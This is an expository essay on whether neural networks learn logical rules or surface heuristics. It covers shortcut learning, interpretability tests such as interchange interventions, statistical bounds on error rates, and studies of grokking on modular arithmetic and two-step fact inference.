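Researchers had found similar shortcuts in ordinary language before SimpleLogic. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen proposed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) that models might use three heuristics for this task. With the lexical overlap heuristic, a model accepts any second sentence made of words from the first, so it would infer "the judge thanked the clerk" from "the clerk thanked the judge". With the subsequence heuristic, it accepts any unbroken stretch of the first sentence. With the constituent heuristic, it accepts any complete grammatical part of the first sentence, so it would infer "the train is late" from "if the train is late, we will walk", treating the condition of a rule as a fact. BERT, one of the best models of the time, performed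 very poorly on test sentences where these heuristics give the wrong answer.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for a different kind of shortcut in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was nearly perfect on new multiplications of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included the written steps.

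To explain the successes, Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results. The subgraph leading up to any node is a partial computation, such as "A and B give C" in the four-letter problem from the first section. They found that the partial computations in correctly solved test problems had appeared in training much more often than those in wrongly solved ones. They concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces seen in training instead of applying a general procedure, and they called this matching linearized subgraph matching.

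This evidence is a correlation, and partial computations that are common in training may also be easier. When GPT-3 correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of those correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. This second finding is harder to explain if the model was following a procedure. However, some surface patterns that the models learned are reliable. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model that uses this pattern always gets that digit right.

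Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, found that a single model can combine heuristics with proper search. They gave four language models word problems with an irrelevant statement added, such as one about Judy's mother in a question about Judy's apples. On one set of school problems, GPT-4 used the irrelevant statement in 35.5% of cases when the statement shared a name with the question, and in 21.1% when it was random. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%. On longer artificial problems, the models chose irrelevant statements more often when the answer was still several steps away. Aoki and colleagues infer that the models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on word overlap beyond that. The models in both studies date from 2020 to early 2024, so these error rates don't describe current models.

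### Methods that stop working beyond the training range

A network can also learn an incomplete version of a method that is exact in principle. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained transformers to imitate 19 finite automata. The simplest is a switch that flips when the input is 1 and stays the same when it is 0. Repeated negation works the same way, because each "not" reverses the truth value.

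One way to find the switch's final state after 100 inputs is to update it 100 times. A transformer with far fewer than 100 layers has to compute the final state in parallel, and Liu and colleagues call any such method a shortcut. A shortcut in this sense can be valid. For the switch, one attention layer can add up the 1s, and the feed-forward part can then work out whether the total is odd.

Transformers learned to imitate all 19 automata with more than 99% accuracy on new sequences in the best of 20 training runs for each. But accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the switch task or used longer sequences than in training.

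The likely reason is that the feed-forward part had to learn which totals are odd from the totals in its training data. With 100 random inputs, about 96% of sequences have between 40 and 60 ones, so the network sees very few examples of totals such as 15 or 85. Accuracy was lower for totals that were rare in training, although Liu and colleagues did not trace the full computation inside the network. Their parallel method would be exact if the network had learned it for every total, but a version learned for only some totals is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because it depends on which totals were common in training.

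Recurrent networks, which process one input at a time and update a stored state, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did transformers that wrote out each state and had a built-in preference for recent text. Both use the step-by-step method, so they only have to learn the individual updates. The parallel method is faster, but it also uses a total that the training data may not cover.

Saparov and colleagues found something similar in their path-finding task, where difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps one must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually one or two, so a network can do well without searching far. A transformer trained on 883 million such problems still had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, although its training had included some problems with that lookahead.

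Their network succeeded because it was trained on a balanced set of problems, in which every lookahead was equally common and no obvious heuristic would work. Balancing the data this way is an alternative to discarding problems, at least for rules with a single condition, and Zhang and colleagues' calculation did not rule it out.

The way the network joins paths helps explain why training on lookaheads of up to 12 generalized only to 14. Saparov and colleagues found that it often joined shorter paths than it could have. It had more layers than the training problems required, so it could solve them without making every join as long as possible. The method is correct, but how the network carries it out depends on the depth of the problems it was trained on.

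Even with good data, the share of eight-layer networks that learned the training problems fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. This experiment used 14 random starting points for each graph size. Larger networks reached a plateau of mediocre performance sooner, but the time they took to get past it had no clear relation to their size.

### Why gradient descent finds heuristics early

Gradient descent makes the small changes to the weights that reduce the error soonest. Counting rules requires few parts, since one attention head can gather the information from the whole text. Even a rough count improves the answers. Forward chaining needs several parts that work together. In the hand-built network, the layer that derives D is useless until an earlier layer has derived C, so improving one part alone may barely reduce the error.

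A heuristic that works also weakens the signal for learning anything better, because an example has less effect on the weights as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. In the three-letter example, the rule count already gives the right answer in 82.5% of cases, and most of the remaining error comes from the other 17.5%.

Language models also pick up simple statistics first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Predictions correlated most closely first with how common each word is, then with how common word pairs are, and then with how common longer sequences are. Correlations with the shorter patterns declined as the longer ones became more predictive. The order was the same in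 transformers and two other architectures. The study doesn't explain why models learn in this order, and it concerns word prediction rather than logic.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, revised in 2026, offers a more exact explanation for one task, determining which pairs of points in a graph are connected by a path. The heuristic is to answer "yes" if both points have many direct connections, which often works in random graphs. A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-point graphs got every pair right in nearly all new random graphs, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-point chains.

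The mathematical analysis uses a simplified transformer. Under certain symmetry assumptions, its weights split into a part that joins paths and a part that only counts connections. Each layer can join three stretches of path, so $L$ layers can handle paths of up to $3^L$ steps, or nine steps with two layers. In the first phase of training, both parts grow because both help with easy cases. In one experiment, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps.

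After that, the outcome depends on the data. When no path connects two points, training penalises the counting part for wrongly answering "yes". When the path between them is too long for the network, the path-joining part cannot find it, and only counting can produce the right answer. If the data contains too many pairs of this second kind, training strengthens the counting heuristic.

This suggests leaving graphs whose paths are too long out of the training data. Trained without them, the same kind of two-layer transformer solved the two-chain graphs that it had failed to solve before. A small proportion of overlong paths did no harm in the simplified transformer. But a network trained only on paths well below its limit did not learn to handle longer ones.

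*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also finds that success depends on the type of graph, in a version of the task where each connection is a separate training example. Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for small transformers, which can score almost perfectly on new problems from the same sampler without learning the algorithm. But the researchers seem too pessimistic about changing the data, since networks learned better methods when trained with balanced lookaheads or with shorter paths.

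Overlong paths less clearly explain the original failure, because BERT has more than enough layers for SimpleLogic. Adding layers also did not help the networks trained on unrestricted random graphs, even though three layers can in theory handle 27 steps and no path through 20 points needs more than 19. In both cases, the network has enough layers for the exact method but still learns a heuristic.

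## What would show that a model has moved from heuristics to rules?

High accuracy on new problems does not show that a model applies a rule, as Zhang and colleagues found with SimpleLogic. To show that it does, researchers have to exclude the other ways it could have reached the same answers. They can do most of this with six tests. Four change the problems, one changes activations inside the network, and one follows the network through training.

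### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described the basic difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus, so the answer should be 5:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

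Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as it fits plus. She could rule out this version of quus by adding larger numbers, but the sceptic can always move the threshold beyond them. Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, because some other function gives the same answers in those cases and different answers elsewhere.

Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means plus rather than quus. The problem for neural networks is more practical, because trained networks do compute functions like quus. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, could repeat something eight times but not nine.

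Even the transformer that Zhang and colleagues programmed by hand is correct only up to depth 10, and it answers "no" to anything deeper. It would still be odd to call its method a heuristic, because it applies the same step in each layer and could handle deeper problems with more layers. A network that had memorised a separate method for each depth could give the same answers up to depth 10, but it would compute them differently, and extra layers would not help it.

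In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a network that departs from an algorithm on a single pair of inputs. Strictly speaking, the network implements a slightly different algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm might still explain the network better, for example if it leads to better predictions or if a larger system tends to correct the odd answer as an error. We can call the answer a mistake only if we take the simpler algorithm as the standard.

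### Four ways to change the problems

**Resampling** keeps the space of possible problems but changes how researchers draw from it. Success on new problems from the training sampler rules out memorised answers. Success on problems from a different sampler also rules out heuristics that depend on the proportions in the training data, such as the link between the number of rules and the answer.

Shuffling the premises is a simple version of this test, because their order does not affect what follows from them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that did arithmetic without written steps. They treated every operation as if the order of the numbers did not matter, although it does in subtraction. These models succeeded on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the premises came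 in random order. A model that passes the resampling test could still be using a heuristic that works for both samplers, or a method that works only for the problem sizes that both samplers produce.

**Greater length or depth** means testing a model on larger problems than it trained on. Length and depth need separate tests. Success rules out methods that work only within the trained range, such as the learned switch that failed on totals it had rarely seen. But the model could still be using a heuristic that works on larger problems. For instance, if the answer to most of the long problems is "yes", a model can do well on them by counting the rules in each problem.

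A model may fail on deeper problems because it relies on heuristics or because it has too few layers. Researchers can check whether the number of layers is the limit by training the same architecture on deeper problems, as Saparov and colleagues did.

**Nonsense words** prevent a model from relying on knowledge about the world. "All whales are mammals; all mammals breathe air; so all whales breathe air" becomes "All wugs are daxes; all daxes are feps; so all wugs are feps". A model could accept the original because its training text often mentions that whales breathe air, and language models, like people, sometimes judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Success with nonsense words rules out that explanation, but the model could still be using heuristics that depend only on the argument's form. BERT, for example, learned shortcuts on SimpleLogic, where the adjectives were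 already effectively meaningless.

A language model may also fail this test because it splits an invented word into pieces that it has rarely seen together. Repeating the test with ordinary words in unlikely combinations, such as a moon made of cheese, would help rule this out.

**New facts and symbols** test whether a model can apply what it has learned to items it was not trained to reason about. For example, researchers can teach a model many separate facts, train it to draw two-step conclusions from some of them, and then test it on facts it has never had to combine. Success rules out the possibility that the model simply stored the conclusions or which facts go together. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models first memorised, then solved new problems from the training distribution, and later, more slowly, solved problems from outside it. The models remained weakest at the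 second step of the inference.

A model can pass the test with a procedure that works for any symbol but is not logically valid. For example, it might apply every rule that mentions a known letter without checking the rule's other conditions. Given the rule "if A and B, then C", it would infer C from A even when B is missing. The test therefore needs problems in which one of a rule's conditions is not met.

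These four tests can exclude many heuristics, but some differences between networks cannot be seen from outside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and one without. Two updates after the input is set, both networks give exactly the same output probabilities, so no number of trials that measure only this output can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit as well gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. The two networks match only on this measurement, and most real networks will be easier to tell apart, but the example shows that collecting more data of the same kind does not always help.

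### Changing an intermediate conclusion

The fifth test changes an intermediate conclusion inside the network and checks whether the answer changes as the rule requires. For example, the network can be given the four-letter problem from the first section with and without the fact B. If some activation records whether the network has derived C, copying it from the problem with B into the problem without B should change the answer about D from "no" to "yes". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching.

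The answer could also change from "no" to "yes" because the copied activation represents the final answer instead of the conclusion C. To test this, we can change the rule "if C, then D" to "if C, then E" in the problem without B. If the activation represents C, copying it into this problem should make the network answer "yes" about E but still "no" about D. An activation that represents the answer "yes" would produce "yes" to both questions.

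He and colleagues applied the same idea to networks that report whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose a network reads 110 and then 100, which makes three 1s, so the answer is "odd". After the first three digits, the researchers replace the activations of some hidden units with their activations from a run on 100. The network should now answer "even", as if it had read 100 twice. If the units held a finished answer instead of a running result, they would push the output towards "odd", because 100 by itself has an odd number of 1s.

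Success rules out the possibility that the network contains the information but doesn't use it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, cannot rule this out. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that detecting information in a layer does not explain how the model uses it to produce its output. For example, a probe might detect C even in a network that answers by counting rules.

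Causal scrubbing is a complementary check, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists among the methods for testing such hypotheses. Researchers replace activations in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if their hypothesis is right. For instance, replacing the activations that represent "C holds" with those from a problem in which a different rule produced C should make no difference.

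Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the network gives the answer that the proposed algorithm requires. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that this average hides where the failures are. At 90% accuracy, the errors could be scattered, or the algorithm could fail on every problem with a particular kind of rule. The paper proposes looking for sets of inputs on which the algorithm matches the network for every pair. These sets are more useful than an average for assessing a claim about rules of logic, because they show where the rule stops applying.

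### When several explanations fit the same network

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every competing explanation. Explanations of neural networks often fail this standard. Two algorithms for exclusive or ("A or B, but not both") show how this can happen. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and accepts if the first holds and the second does not. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accepts if either holds. Both give the same output in all four possible cases.

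Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms, searched for where the network might be running each one, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

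In a wider experiment with other functions and sizes, no network had just one interpretation of its circuits. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

Those numbers probably exaggerate the problem for logical inference. Apart from added noise, each network had only four possible inputs, so there were few cases where two explanations could predict different outputs. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn more functions at once, up to four. Researchers have many more chances to tell algorithms apart when a network solves thousands of different definite-clause problems.

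The problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. These circuits implement identical functions, so the uncertainty in this case is only about which components are involved. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related point about ablation. If removing a component damages performance, that shows only the effect of that particular ablation, and other parts of the network may also perform the same function.

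He and colleagues also found differences between separately trained networks that accuracy alone would not have revealed. All 30 of their odd-or-even networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that passed the intervention test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In a family of language models that recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two attention heads, while a smaller and a larger model each needed three. A different number of components does not prove a different algorithm, since a network can spread one variable over several units.

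A more serious difficulty is matching parts of a network to steps of an algorithm. Trained networks seldom have one neuron that represents "C holds". Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Earlier work found no groups of neurons that corresponded directly to these steps. The researchers found the steps after rotating the space of activations in a layer, which means reading weighted sums of neurons' activations instead of individual neurons.

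A rotation is a simple translation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, allows much more complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. One assumption is that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated enough translation can then calculate the algorithm's intermediate values itself and set the activations so that the network produces the required output. A perfect fit then results from the translation's own computation and is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

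One experiment tested whether Pythia models follow a proposed algorithm for completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation between the model's activations and this variable, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

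Two controls exposed the problem. The flexible translation failed on names missing from the data used to fit it, and linear translations, which include rotations, followed the model's actual ability during training much more closely. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations, and some networks do store information in non-linear ways. But the claim that a model derives C before D is much stronger if the translation works on new symbols and the same search finds nothing in an untrained copy of the model.

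### Accuracy and mechanism during training

In the sixth test, researchers repeat their measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. If a rule has replaced a heuristic, accuracy should rise on problems where the heuristic fails, and the circuit for the rule should form at about the same time. Ablating the circuit should undo the improvement. This result would rule out the possibility that the supposed circuit was there from the start and had nothing to do with the improvement.

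Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show the value of this comparison. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer translation fitted the model almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first, so its fit did not show what the model had learned. The linear translation's fit improved at roughly the same time as the model's performance.

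Even so, if a network's circuits and accuracy change at the same time, both changes may result from something else in training. One may also change without the other. Some networks begin to generalise long after fitting their training data but don't form the circuit that researchers expected. He and colleagues found other networks in which the size of the smallest sufficient circuit changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

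A sudden rise in accuracy does not by itself show that a network has discovered a rule, because the choice of metric can create such a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all $k$ of its tokens are correct, and each token is correct with probability $p$ independently of the others. The probability of a correct answer is then $p^k$, which can rise sharply when $k$ is large even if $p$ improves gradually.

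| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 10 tokens | Exact match on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

When accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer rises from about 11% to about 60%. A model can improve this much without adopting a new method. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that apparently sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth when nearly correct answers received partial credit.

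Exact match is often the right standard in logic, because a proof with one invalid step is not a proof. But it is a poor way to tell when a network's mechanism changed, because it can make gradual improvement look sudden. With partial credit, the average score may rise smoothly even if the network switches abruptly from a heuristic to a rule on one type of problem after another.

Measures of the mechanism can jump for the same reason. He and colleagues count the units in the smallest circuit that passes a threshold, such as 90%. In one network, the best set of three units crossed that threshold between two checkpoints, so the circuit size fell from four to three. A change from 89.9% to 90.1% would be enough to cause this drop.

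### How many clean trials a claim needs

Rules of inference have no exceptions, so a claim that a model applies one reliably is a claim that its errors are very rare. Suppose a model gets each problem wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it gets $n$ problems right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

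$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred trials without an error therefore show only that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If there is one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

Claims about mechanisms obey a more general version of this bound. He and colleagues prove that a procedure which is certain to establish a true claim eventually, and has at most a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false one, needs on average at least

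$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. Here $D$ is the information that each trial provides, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the closest one that would make the claim false. For a model that never errs and the claim that its error rate is below $p$, $D$ is approximately $p$. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the formula then gives the same 3,000 trials for an error rate of 0.1%. For the two noisy networks with identical outputs, $D$ is zero, so no number of trials is enough.

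Testing whether a circuit's success rate exceeds a threshold takes roughly four times as many interventions when the distance between the rate and the threshold is halved. Researchers commonly estimate the rate on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate is high enough. In tests on six small language models, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Part of the reason is that the circuit with the best score among many candidates has often scored above its true rate by chance.

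It is also easier to show that something exists than to show that it doesn't. Researchers can show that some pair of attention heads is enough for a task by finding one such pair, but to show that no pair is enough, they must rule out every pair, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. Likewise, finding a circuit that applies modus ponens is easier than showing that no heuristic also influences the answers.

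The 3/n bound assumes independent trials. If 3,000 problems come from 30 templates, and a model tends to get all or none of the problems from a template right, they provide little more evidence than 30 trials. The bound also applies only to the sampled distribution. A machine that computes quus would answer 3,000 random additions of numbers below 57 correctly. Its error rate on such additions would indeed be below 0.1%, but it would get every sum that includes a number of 57 or more wrong.

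## Does long training replace memorised answers with a rule?

In some experiments, a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then fairly suddenly gets nearly all of them right. This pattern, which researchers call grokking, suggests that a network can change its method even when its old one already gets every training example right.

### The first reports

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps around at 97. The numbers appeared as arbitrary symbols, so the network had to learn how they were related from the equations alone. With half the table as training data, the network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign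 of generalising before 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all the remaining equations right.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a task about rearranging five objects, networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table took 40% to 50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed, so going from 30% to 25% makes training five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training and unseen equations rises at about the same time, and grokking does not occur.

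With weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, the networks needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most other changes to training. But long training does not always lead to a rule. On some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks did not generalise within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition on a circle

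Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 had learned to turn addition into rotation.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 sit at equal distances around a circle, so 3 is three sevenths of a turn and 6 is six sevenths. Adding the two turns gives nine sevenths, which ends at the same point as two sevenths, so the answer is 2. The method needs no separate step to subtract 7, because a full turn returns to the starting point.

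The network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole number $k$ of turns divided by the modulus. It then combines the two numbers with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The attention and feed-forward parts compute these products. The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ the score

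$$\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network does this for several values of $k$, called frequencies, and adds the scores. These are the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7 with two frequencies:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
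| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but wrong answers that score high on one frequency score low on another. Combining frequencies matters more for larger tables. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

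Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The feed-forward neurons pass on the result along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the researchers removed only those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

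Not all networks add this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms. But using angles is fairly common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, learned to add numbers shown in images with the same trigonometric identities.

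This network does well on coverage. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on all the others, where its accuracy came close to 100%. Training and testing together covered every pair in the table, so there are no unchecked problems that could contain an exception. But the network has no angle for a number it was not trained on, so its method cannot extend to new symbols as a rule of logic does.

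### Three phases of training

The network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply after about 10,000 passes through the training data. To see whether the algorithm appeared just as suddenly, Nanda and colleagues tested checkpoints by measuring the error with only the five frequencies kept, and the error on the training pairs with those five removed.

In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. Removing the five frequencies made little difference because the network was not yet using them. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, accuracy on training and unseen pairs barely changed, but removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more as the network gradually replaced stored answers with the algorithm. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the remaining stored answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

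So the network had built the algorithm well before accuracy jumped. Presumably the stored answers added misleading scores on unseen pairs, which outweighed the algorithm's scores until the stored answers shrank. The evidence for a change in mechanism is unusually good because it combines checkpoints with ablation. However, the measurements require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok.

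### Why smaller weights can favour a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the two methods compete for weight. Training with weight decay minimises

$$\text{error on the training data}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still reduce the error by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes it more confident. That usually takes larger weights, and the second term penalises them. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same scores with smaller weights.

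Suppose a memorising circuit and a general one both favour the right answer by the same margin, but the squared weights add up to 900 in the first and 400 in the second. If the penalty on weights is $\alpha/2$ times this sum, it is $450\alpha$ for the first and $200\alpha$ for the second. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the network's answers on the training data stay the same. Grokking also requires the network to learn the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one, because otherwise it would never go through a phase of memorising.

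A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store something for every additional example. A general circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency doesn't fall. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that had fully generalised. The two circuits are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and memorising is more efficient below it.

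This led to the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it is trained further on a small enough part of its data. In tests, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero once the remaining dataset was below a fairly sharp threshold, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Training dismantled the general circuit even though it gave the right answer for every remaining example. Finding a rule in a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule will survive further training.

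Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that ended up with a mixture of the two circuits. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six settled at middling accuracy on unseen pairs, and one of these reached 83%. Such a score probably comes from an exact method competing with stored answers here, rather than from a heuristic.

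### Other explanations of the delay

Grokking can happen without weight decay, which is the main difficulty for Varma and colleagues' explanation. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run on division, although Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions). Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. They also do not explain why the general circuit develops so slowly.

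*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the size of the weights. As the weights grow, the error on training data typically falls and then stays low, while the error on unseen data falls and then rises again. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data at once, but it generalises only after its weights have shrunk to the range where error on unseen data is low. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues consider this explanation compatible with their own and treat large initial weights as one possible cause of the slow learning.

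Other researchers have attributed grokking to sudden spikes in the error during training, or to a random walk among solutions that all fit the training data. Nanda and colleagues found that their network's circuit for modular addition grew gradually, which is evidence against the random-walk explanation, at least for that task.

The accuracy curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, or even whether there is a circuit. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delayed rise in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no layers in which a circuit could form. They also induced grokking in arithmetic by adding irrelevant inputs.

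### Combining two stored facts

Inference over facts is closer to deduction than modular addition, which has a small, fixed table of answers. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of inference using invented facts. The task is like concluding from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second. The question "When was Barack's wife born?" doesn't name her, so the network must identify her without writing out the intermediate step.

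Their world had 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts, for 40,000 facts in total. An eight-layer transformer learned all of them, along with many two-step conclusions. The two-step conclusions in training used only 95% of the facts. The network learned the other 5% individually and never had to combine them.

After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of the new conclusions from the practised facts right. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of them right. It still got none of the conclusions from the unpractised facts right, even after two million steps.

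The ratio of two-step conclusions to single facts in the training data determined the speed of grokking. Adding entities at the same ratio made no real difference, so Wang and colleagues argue that the critical factor is the distribution of the data rather than its size. In one run the ratio was 7.2, with about 274,000 conclusions drawn from 38,000 of the 40,000 single facts. Memorising all the facts and conclusions takes about 314,000 entries. A general circuit needs at most 80,000, because it stores each fact no more than twice. Adding more conclusions from the same facts increases only the storage needed for memorising.

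At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7% of the new conclusions right before it had finished fitting the training data. But at that ratio, the training data contained about 95% of the conclusions that the practised facts allow, so very few were left to generalise to.

The circuit explains the failure on unpractised facts. Wang and colleagues traced it using activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an internal activation into the word it would produce if it were the final output. The lower five layers look up the first fact and produce the bridge entity. The upper layers use that entity to look up the second fact, so the second fact must also be stored there. Training provides no incentive to store facts in the upper layers if they never appear as a second step. The logit lens could find the bridge entity before grokking, but the entity's influence on the answer grew strongly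 during grokking.

In comparison tasks, the network learned, for instance, the ages of many entities and had to identify the younger of two. It again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on unpractised facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network needs only one copy of each fact: the lower layers can retrieve both ages at once, and the upper layers only have to compare them.

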